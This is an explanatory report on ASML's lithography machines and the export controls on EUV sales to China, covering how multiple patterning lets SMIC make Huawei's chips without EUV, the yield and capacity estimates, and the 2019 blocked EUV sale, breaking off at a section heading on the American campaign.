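# ASML's lithography machines and China's advanced chips: the export controls and their effect up to December 2026

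## What does ASML make, and what did the New York Times report?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, including the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). No other company makes EUV machines, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. No Chinese chipmaker has been able to buy one, because the Dutch government, under pressure from three US administrations, stopped the first sale in 2019 and has allowed none since.

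Chinese firms still make advanced chips using older ASML machines, but they make far fewer than foreign firms do. A bill before Congress in December 2026 would cut China off from some of the older machines too, so it matters in Washington how much of the shortfall comes from the lack of newer ones.

### How a fab makes a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electrical circuit. The basic part of the circuit is the transistor, a switch that turns a current on or off. A computer does its arithmetic with very large numbers of these switches. Smaller transistors generally use less power, and more of them fit into the same area. A modern chip holds billions of transistors on a square centimetre, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF.

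Chipmakers build chips in fabrication plants, or fabs. They make them in batches on a wafer, a thin silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across, and later cut the wafer into separate chips. The newest fabs can each cost over $30 billion, according to ITIF.

Inside the fab, a wafer goes through the same cycle once for each layer of the chip. As ASML describes it, the fab lays a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a substance that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and baking and developing fix the pattern. Reactive gases then eat away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon to adjust its electrical behaviour. It then strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer. The whole process has hundreds of steps and can take six months. An error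 in one layer can ruin a chip, so fabs closely track their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

The industry sorts chipmaking technology into generations, or process nodes, with names such as "14 nm", "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm". A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. The names once referred to the size of a real feature on the chip, but now they are only labels. A lower number means a newer generation with more tightly packed transistors. Each manufacturer picks its own labels, so two firms' "7 nm" chips may differ.

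Lithography largely determines how tightly a fab can pack its transistors. The machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Its optics shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer. Then the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again. The fastest machines print in almost 100 places on each wafer and process up to 275 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics*. That is more than seven exposures a second, and each must line up with the layers underneath to within a few nanometres.

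### DUV, immersion and EUV machines

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines, and lithography has advanced largely by moving to shorter wavelengths. When ASML started in 1984, chipmakers used mercury lamps that produced 436 nm light, and they later moved to 365 nm, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines came next, with lasers that produce 248 nm or 193 nm light. DUV machines still print most of the layers in the world's chips. Even fabs with EUV machines reserve them for the most intricate layers and print many of the others with DUV.

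The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which ASML developed in 2003. They hold a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The laser's wavelength stays at 193 nm, but the water lets the optics focus light from a wider range of angles, which gives finer lines. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus, cannot exceed 1 without the water and reaches 1.35 with it. Immersion machines are the best that Chinese chipmakers have been able to buy. To get lines finer than one exposure allows, these chipmakers print a single layer in several passes, which is called multiple patterning.

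EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth that of the light in an immersion machine. A chipmaker using EUV can often print a layer in one exposure instead of several, which saves masks and process steps and tends to raise the yield.

EUV light occurs naturally in outer space, but on Earth ASML has to make it from tin. A generator shoots tiny drops of molten tin at 70 metres per second, and a weak laser pulse flattens each drop. A much stronger pulse then vaporises the drop into a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. To get enough light for mass production, the machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. The German firm Trumpf supplies the lasers.

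EUV light is also hard to steer. Most materials absorb it, so a lens would absorb the light instead of focusing it. Air absorbs it too, so ASML replaced the lenses with mirrors and put them in a vacuum. Each mirror has more than 100 layers, designed to reflect as much of the light as possible, and its surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. ASML calculates that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be one millimetre tall. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and has made the optics in all of ASML's lithography machines since the late 1980s. The mirrors have a lower numerical aperture than immersion lenses, but the much shorter wavelength of EUV light more than makes up for it.

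The finished machine is the size of a school bus. It has 100,000 parts, weighs nearly 200 tons and ships in 40 freight containers on three Boeing 747 cargo planes and 20 trucks, according to *EUV*, Intel's account of the machine at its Oregon fab.

This largely explains why ASML has no competitor in EUV. A rival would have to master the light source, the mirrors and the vacuum system, and make them work together all day in a factory. It would also need suppliers as specialised as Zeiss and Trumpf. ASML has 5,100 suppliers across its whole business. Development would also take time. Early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm before settling on 13.5 nm, which tin plasma produces well. ASML introduced its present family of EUV machines in 2013 but did not ship one fit for high-volume manufacturing until 2018.

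ASML now sells two versions of its EUV machine. The newer one, High NA, has larger mirrors that raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, and ASML expects it to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. A High NA machine costs about €350 million and a standard EUV machine costs between €170 million and €200 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, a German news report on ASML's 2025 results.

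The price for the standard machine looks too low for the latest models. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines sold in 2025, four of them High NA, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion, an average of about €242 million each. If the four High NA machines sold for €350 million each, the other 44 still averaged roughly €230 million.

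Immersion machines cost about a third as much. ASML's sales of them were €9.67 billion in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*, and rose by about €0.6 billion in 2025. ASML sold 131 of the machines in 2025, according to the Japanese broadcaster Radio Nikkei (2026), so the average price was about €78 million.

| Machine | Wavelength | Optics | Approximate price | ASML's sales in 2025 |
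|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | Lenses, with water above the wafer | €78 million | 131 |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | Mirrors in a vacuum | €170–230 million | 44 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | Larger mirrors in a vacuum | €350 million | 4 |

### The companies that design and make the chips

Few companies both design and manufacture advanced chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs chips but owns no factories. It is "by far" the world leader in the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models (Michigan Public, 2025). Its engineers send each finished design as a computer file to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips (EMC², *The Chip of the Iceberg*, 2026). TSMC is one of ASML's main customers for EUV machines.

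Huawei and SMIC divide the work in China in much the same way. Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment, is the country's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* places it ahead of Cambricon, a specialist chip company, and the chip units of the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu. The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which cut it off from American technology. Since then Huawei has become the central company in the Chinese state's effort to build a domestic chip industry, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

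Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes Huawei's most advanced chips. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls SMIC China's top chipmaker and describes its engineers in Beijing working around the clock to expand output at 14 nm and 7 nm.

SMIC's 7 nm chips are comparable to those TSMC released in 2018, according to the German broadcaster DW, and they trail 5 nm and 3 nm chips in speed, power efficiency and production cost. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor from Huawei and SMIC, was the most advanced chip from any Chinese fab when Huawei launched it in late 2025. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis likened its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026).

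### The New York Times article of February 2026

China's chip industry lags in quantity as well as quality. In February 2026 the New York Times published Meaghan Tobin's article "How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough". Tobin reports that China has spent a very large sum of money on the industry but makes few AI chips, partly because it lacks ASML's machines.

China has spent more than $150 billion on building up its chip industry. At ITIF's price for a new fab, that would pay for about five of the most advanced fabs. The true total may well be higher. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* cites the New York Times for a figure of some $150 billion and warns that it could be far too low, because private and government-linked companies have also invested tens of billions of dollars. MERICS counts more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion,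 or roughly $100 billion) since 2014 from the state investment vehicle known as the Big Fund, which excludes spending by local governments and private investors. These totals measure somewhat different things, so $150 billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

Tobin cites Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who forecast that Chinese companies would make 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026 as foreign companies. The article came out at the start of that year. Fist's figure counts chips, which vary a good deal in power. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power instead, and puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

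Fist also estimates that foreign companies make 70 times as much memory capacity as Chinese ones. AI chips need large amounts of memory to keep their processors supplied with data. The ratio makes most sense for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, because Chinese production of it has barely started. It can hardly refer to all memory, since a 70-fold gap would leave all Chinese firms together with less than 2 percent of the market. The Chinese firm CXMT alone has about 8 percent of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, according to Radio Nikkei.

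Tobin describes the cause more cautiously than the headline figures might suggest. Tobin calls the missing machines "one reason" that China lags and "a major chokehold" on its industry, but not the only reason or the main one. Even a severe shortage of these machines may not be what limits China's output of AI chips. If Chinese firms run out of high-bandwidth memory before they run out of processors, an EUV machine at SMIC would give them better processors and perhaps more of them, but few additional usable AI chips.

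Memory and lithography are also not fully separate explanations. Memory makers outside China now depend on EUV machines too, as heise online notes, and print more layers with them in each generation. Some of the memory gap could therefore come from China's lack of ASML's EUV machines. Fist's two ratios show the size of the shortfall, but they are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes. That would require estimating how many AI chips Chinese firms would make, and how good those chips would be, if ASML had been free to sell to them.

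## How do Chinese firms print advanced chips without EUV machines?

Chinese chipmakers use immersion DUV machines and print the finest layers of a chip in several passes. TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV, which shows that the method works. It gets harder as the lines get finer, because finer lines need more passes, and each pass takes machine time and risks spoiling the wafer.

### The limit of a single exposure

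A short formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, or one line plus one gap. The half-pitch is half that distance, which is the width of a line if lines and gaps are equal. The wavelength and numerical aperture describe the machine's light and optics, and the factor k1 stands for the rest of the process, including the angle at which light strikes the mask, the design of the mask and the quality of the photoresist. A lower k1 means finer lines but less room for error. For evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25 in one exposure, and 0.3 is a demanding but practical value.

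| Machine | Calculation with k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 | 43 nm | 86 nm |
| Standard EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 | 12 nm | 25 nm |
| High NA EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 | 7 nm | 15 nm |

A machine limited to 43 nm can make a "7 nm" chip because node names are labels, and the real lines are much wider than 7 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown report from SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) put the tightest wiring in TSMC's N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process, at a pitch of about 40 nm. An immersion machine therefore falls short by a factor of about two, and chipmakers have to make up the difference with multiple patterning.

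Only some layers of a chip need multiple patterning. The wiring sits in layers above the transistors, and the wires get coarser towards the top. In Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 80 to 82 nm in the fifth to seventh wiring layers. This corresponds to a k1 of about 0.28 and is about as fine as DUV can print in a single pass. The top layer's wires have a pitch of 4,600 nm, which much older machines can print.

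### Printing one layer in several passes

The simplest kind of multiple patterning is litho-etch-litho-etch. If a layer needs lines at a pitch of 43 nm, half the smallest pitch one exposure can print, the designers split the pattern between two masks, each with every other line. The fab prints the first mask and etches its lines into a hard film on top of the wafer. It then applies fresh photoresist, prints the second mask so that its lines fall in the gaps between the first set, and etches again. The film now holds the full pattern, and a final etch transfers it to the layer below. A third mask would reduce the pitch to about 29 nm.

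This only works if the second exposure lands in the right place. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay". If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to one side, gaps that should all measure 21.5 nm alternate between 24.5 nm and 18.5 nm. Wires that end up too close together may leak current or short-circuit. Every chip needs good overlay between one layer and the next, but litho-etch-litho-etch also needs it within a single layer.

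Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure for the lines themselves:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of, say, 80 nm.
2. It covers the wafer with a thin, even film, which coats the top and both sides of each mandrel.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides of the mandrels.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each mandrel stood, so there are twice as many lines and the pitch is 40 nm.
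5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

The thickness of the film sets the width of the lines, and fabs can control that thickness very closely. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4. Each printed line then produces four, so a pitch of 80 nm shrinks to 20 nm.

Spacers form long parallel lines that loop around the ends of the mandrels, but a circuit needs separate pieces of wire, so the fab has to cut the lines with more masks. Those cuts need good overlay. Errors in the mandrels also carry through to the final pattern. If the mandrels are slightly too wide, the gaps between the finished lines alternate between wide and narrow.

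| Method | Exposures for the basic lines | Finest pitch if one exposure reaches 86 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 86 nm |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | 2 | 43 nm |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 1, plus cuts | 43 nm |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 1, plus cuts | about 21 nm |

SMIC, which manufactures the Kirin 9030, needs quadruple patterning to make the chip's lowest wiring layer, which has a pitch of 32.5 nm. Double patterning would require printing mandrels at 65 nm, with a k1 of about 0.23, which is below the physical limit of 0.25. Ahmad and Wagner also inferred quadruple patterning in the chip's fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. The fins are about 32 nm apart, which fits a printed pattern of 128 nm divided by four. In theory, a standard EUV machine could print either pattern in one exposure with a comfortable k1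 of about 0.4.

### Why extra passes are expensive

Each exposure needs its own mask and machine time. AEI, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of the most critical layers need two or four passes on an immersion machine. AEI estimates that Chinese fabs therefore use 1.5 to 2 times as much immersion machine time per wafer as TSMC, which also uses EUV.

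Extra passes also reduce the number of wafers a fab can finish. For SMIC, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) assumed in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that each wafer needs 60 exposures on the best immersion machines, and that each machine makes 165 exposures an hour, half of ASML's own figure for its latest model. A machine running nonstop at that rate would finish about 2,000 wafers a month. They had heard that SMIC would put 15 such machines in its first 7 nm fab, enough for about 30,000 wafers a month. Ten more exposures per wafer would cut that output by a seventh.

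Multiple patterning also creates more chances for defects, because every pass has its own coating, baking, developing, etching and cleaning, and each of these can leave a particle or a misplaced edge. As an illustration, if each added step leaves 99.5 percent of the chips undamaged, about 82 percent survive 40 added steps (0.995 to the power of 40). If each step leaves 99 percent undamaged, only about 67 percent survive. A fab that relies on multiple patterning therefore needs very low defect rates at every step, and these take time to achieve.

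### TSMC's example and the Mate 60

TSMC had already made 7 nm chips at scale without EUV. According to Patel and colleagues, it used ASML's NXT:1980i immersion machine to raise production of its first 7 nm process to over 100,000 wafers a month, with very high yields. Intel used the same series for its comparable process. TSMC then introduced EUV in a later version, N7+. Huawei was the only customer for N7+ and among the first for TSMC's 5 nm process, before US rules ended its access in late 2020.

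SMIC therefore knew that its machines were good enough, and it had hired former TSMC engineers from Taiwan. Its Shanghai fab has made 7 nm chips since July 2021, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from CSIS, another Washington think tank. SMIC calls the first version of its 7 nm process N+1 and the second N+2.

Few people outside the industry paid much attention until August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC made it on N+2. The chip brought Huawei back into the 5G phone market. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and measures them, published images of the chip's structure. Patel and colleagues thought the transistors and lower wiring layers in the images looked clean, and judged that N+2 had the density of a true 7 nm process.

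Patel and colleagues also compared a small processor core that appears in both the Kirin 9000S and a 2022 Qualcomm chip. Samsung had made the Qualcomm chip on a nominally newer 4 nm-class process, yet the two cores had about the same speed and power use. This is good evidence that SMIC's process worked well, but the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it was. They attributed part of the result to Samsung's poor yields, and TSMC would have been a tougher benchmark.

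### What the Kirin 9030 teardowns measured

Huawei stayed on N+2 for its next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. When it launched the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 series in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights largely settled the question by measuring the chip. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, and described it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. N+3 was significantly denser than N+2 but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights later reconstructed the whole manufacturing sequence, including the patterning method for each layer, in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

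Ahmad and Wagner published detailed figures in June 2026. They cut thin slices through the chip and through a cheap MediaTek phone processor made on TSMC's N6 line, then imaged both with an electron microscope. N6 is a useful comparison because it is in the same class as N+3, but TSMC was free to use EUV for it. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they give.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
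|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of second wiring layer | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of third wiring layer | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | – | 113 million | 108 million |

A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip, so its size largely determines how many transistors fit. N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6. It is about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process and, by Epoch AI's figures, half as dense as the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

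In 2023, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be making genuine 5 nm chips for Huawei by 2025 or 2026, with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre. The chip arrived on time, but its measured density was lower than forecast. SMIC's N+3 process is closer to a very good 7 nm process, although it is often called 5 nm-class.

The 32.5 nm pitch attracted attention because it is finer than the 36 nm in the first chips from Intel's new 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison "cherry picked", although they put it in their title. The lowest wiring layer only connects transistors inside a cell, and a chip's speed and density also depend on all the layers above it. Intel also moved the power supply to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the need for such a fine pitch.

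Besides printing finer lines, SMIC got much of its density from the layout of its transistors. It uses two fins per transistor, as TSMC does in the dense version of N6, where earlier processes used three or four. Using fewer fins saves space but gives a weaker current. SMIC also places an electrical contact directly over the working part of the transistor, while N6 places it off to one side. Chipmakers with EUV also use these techniques, so SMIC has already made some of the improvements it might otherwise have kept for later.

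The finest layer shows signs that it was hard to make. Its wire trenches taper more than those in the layers above, and its wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, a pattern typical of quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner measured only a few slices, so these sizes are approximate.

SMIC's process is also some way behind in energy efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core on a standard test of integer arithmetic, while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Some of this gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind the newest ones, rather than from SMIC's process.

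### How many of the chips work?

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates vary widely. In March 2025, CSIS put its 7 nm yield at about 20 percent. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. TechPowerUp (2025) adds that this was double the yield of a year before. Wccftech reported that the Japanese bank Mizuho estimated about 30 percent for 2025. In 2023, Patel and colleagues called SMIC's yields good and dismissed rumours of 10 percent as nonsense.

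Much of the disagreement could come from the size of the chips. Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to catch one. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where e is about 2.718, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that D was about 0.14 at SMIC, roughly twice the level in TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. The table below applies the formula to three sizes of die, a die being a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The last column uses the value of D that would produce CSIS's 20 percent on the largest die.

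| Die | Area | D = 0.07 (TSMC) | D = 0.14 | D = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 phone chip | 140 mm² | 91% | 82% | 71% |
| Ascend 950 die | 400 mm² | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 mm² | 63% | 39% | 20% |

With D at 0.14, the largest die yields 39 percent, very close to the Financial Times figure. Even with D at 0.24, about seven in ten phone chips would work. So the same SMIC production line could have good yields for phone chips and poor yields for AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call SMIC's 7 nm yields poor and give the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's as one reason.

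I would not put too much weight on the match, though.

The formula assumes that any defect ruins a die, but designers often include spare circuits so that a slightly damaged chip can still be sold. Some yield figures may also include losses in packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into a finished chip. CSIS's sources said that only about 75 percent of Ascend 910Cs survived packaging. TSMC made many of the dies in the 910C, which Huawei ordered through shell companies, so a yield figure for that product may partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

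Yield estimates for SMIC's newer process are even less reliable. AEI mentions yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process, and a press report reposted on the SemiWiki forum gives about 30 percent. AEI's figure comes from a trade-press article of March 2025, months before the first N+3 phone went on sale, so it is weak evidence of N+3's yield in mass production.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phones but will not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields on such large chips will be low. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3 and has two dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² each in the 910C, probably to improve yield. If the defect density (D) stayed at 0.14 per cm², the smaller dies would raise the yield from 39 to 57 percent, though a newer process usually starts with more defects.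 Viability also depends on the buyer. Nvidia would not accept such yields because it can use TSMC, but Huawei cannot, and the Chinese state helps to pay.

### What the chips cost and how many wafers SMIC makes

In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that making a 5 nm chip without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer at that node, so the whole wafer would cost a little under 20 percent more, not counting any loss of yield. AEI cites the same trade-press article for a higher figure, that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's.

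AEI's figures for price and yield are consistent only if the price is per wafer. If 60 percent of the chips of a given design worked at TSMC and 20 percent at SMIC, SMIC would need three times as many wafers for the same number of chips, and each working chip would cost more than four times as much. Yield therefore affects the final cost far more than the extra lithography does. Even so, Tsai and Li report that the Ascend production line first became profitable when its yield reached about 40 percent.

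Estimates of capacity also differ by more than a factor of two:

| Source | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC at 7 nm | 20,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC at 7 nm and below | 45,000 by end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| TrendForce, February 2026 | All of China at 7 nm and 5 nm level | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |

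The last row comes from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which cites Nikkei. The article doesn't say what period its wafer count covers, but the industry normally counts wafers by the month. Some of Nikkei's sources also described a target of adding another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

The estimates may differ partly because Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, meaning what SMIC's fabs could process, while Nikkei's figure is for output. A fab with new machines may run well below capacity for months while engineers adjust the process. If Nikkei is right, SMIC also missed or delayed at least one goal. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes CSIS's sources as saying that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025.

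Reasonable estimates of how many AI dies SMIC could make differ by more than a factor of four, because both its yield and its capacity are uncertain. About 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910C's fit on a wafer. If SMIC made nothing else, 20,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would give 320,000 good dies a month, and 45,000 wafers at a 40 percent yield would give 1.44 million. SMIC makes fewer AI dies than it could, because it uses most of its capacity for phone chips and other small processors, which make better business sense at current yields.

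SMIC will soon not be the only Chinese firm making advanced chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its smaller rival Hua Hong, on the government's orders. Hua Hong expects to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. For comparison, TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

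### How much further can DUV go?

Engineers who have studied SMIC's chips expect at least one more generation from DUV, and perhaps two. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that in a successor process, N+4, SMIC could reduce the height of the standard cell from 228 to 198 nm and the spacing between transistor gates from 57 to 54 nm, which is close to the gate spacing Intel once reached without EUV. They estimate that this would give about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process.

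This would be difficult because more layers would need quadruple patterning. The third wiring layer would have to go from a pitch of 40 nm to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then require mandrels at a 70 nm pitch and a k1 of just under 0.25, slightly beyond the physical limit. The second layer, at 36 nm, would be almost exactly at the limit, so SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning there too. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself, but expect all of them together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3.

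A further generation, N+5, could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. SMIC could then widen some of the pitches on the front and still fit about 164 million transistors into a square millimetre, similar to the faster version of Intel's 18A. Moving the wiring would require SMIC to thin the wafer and align patterns on both sides, which adds expensive steps. Ahmad and Wagner think that shrinking the transistors beyond that point would be increasingly unattractive.

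Other analysts expect less. In early 2025, CSIS thought SMIC would remain at 7 nm, or perhaps "a flawed 5 nm", for many years. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), described it as stuck at 7 nm because of the equipment controls. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, and expects TSMC to have about twice SMIC's transistor density throughout. None of the analysts cited here expects SMIC to catch up with TSMC using DUV, but they differ on how much money and lost yield China will accept for each further step. Patel and colleagues likewise think ASML's NXT:1980 machines could probably go beyond 7 nm if someone subsidised the cost.

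Huawei is also trying to get around the limit by stacking layers of silicon. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two or more layers and bonds them face to face, which fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei launched the first phone chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026, according to *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

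Stacking does not make the lines on any layer finer, and each extra layer is another piece of silicon for SMIC to make and bond without a fault. Stacking also makes density figures hard to compare. Huawei plans to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, but that figure adds up all the layers in the stack. Ahmad and Wagner counted the same way for AMD's MI450X, an AI chip due in 2026 that TSMC makes with EUV, and got 460 million.

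## How was the first EUV sale to China stopped?

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, before ASML shipped the machine, and the government did not issue a new one. The first Trump administration had spent months pressing the Dutch to stop the sale, because it could not forbid the sale under US law.

### The order

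SMIC ordered the machine in April 2018, according to Nikkei Asian Review (2019). The order came shortly after Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American technology. ASML has never named the customer, but Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* notes that Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC. Most reports put the price at $120 million to $150 million. Nikkei put it at about €150 million including service contracts, more than SMIC's profit for 2018.

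TSMC had ordered eight EUV machines by then, Samsung six and Intel three, according to DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018). One machine would not have been enough for SMIC to run a large production line, but SMIC could have used it to start learning the technology. Samsung and TSMC spent years on trial and error with EUV before using it in production, according to The Wire China, an online magazine.

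In May 2018 Nikkei expected the machine to arrive by early 2019, according to CDRinfo's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System* (2018). By November 2019 Nikkei's sources were describing a plan to deliver it at the end of that year. Neither report explains the delay. On the first schedule, ASML could have shipped the machine while its licence was still valid.

### Why ASML needed a Dutch licence

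EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee of Western countries, in 1996, according to Clarke's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. CoCom's members could veto each other's exports. Wassenaar's members agree on a common list of goods, but each government decides for itself which exports to license.

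According to van Gerven's *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, the list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or can print features of 45 nm or smaller. The first limit covers EUV machines but not immersion machines, whose light is exactly 193 nm. The second doesn't cover immersion machines either, because the list's formula for feature size uses a fixed k1 factor of 0.35, which gives 50 nm for them. ASML could therefore keep selling immersion machines to China.

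Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, told reporters that the company could sell EUV machines to any of the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement but needed a special licence for China, which is not a member. This was a simplification, because ASML also sells EUV machines to TSMC in Taiwan, which is not a member either. The Dutch government can license a sale to a non-member, as it did for China in 2018.

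### Why Washington could not forbid the sale

Under the de minimis rule in US export law, a foreign-made product needs a US licence if its US-made content exceeds a set share of its value. For high-tech goods going to China, the share was generally 25 percent. The Dutch trade minister, Sigrid Kaag (2020), told parliament in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma* that only American parts that are themselves under US export control count towards this share. A $150 million machine would therefore need a licence under this rule if such parts were worth more than $37.5 million.

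According to one of Reuters' sources, the US Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell short of the threshold. A source told Nikkei that ASML made a fifth of the components for its machines at its plant in Connecticut. This is roughly consistent with the audit, but it is only a loose check because it counts components rather than their value. The administration's behaviour is better evidence, because it would have had little reason to spend a year lobbying the Dutch if it could have required a US licence.

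Washington could also change the rule. Reuters reported in November 2019 that the Commerce Department was considering lowering the threshold in some cases. With a threshold of 10 percent, for example, $15 million of controlled American parts would have been enough for the rule to apply. Dutch members of parliament asked Kaag in February 2020 whether this would be legal. She replied that countries are free to add their own rules to what they agree under Wassenaar, and that the cabinet would wait for a formal American position before responding.

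The 25 percent threshold exists only in US law, although Clarke treats it as part of the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to Kaag, no individual EU country has a similar rule.

### The American campaign

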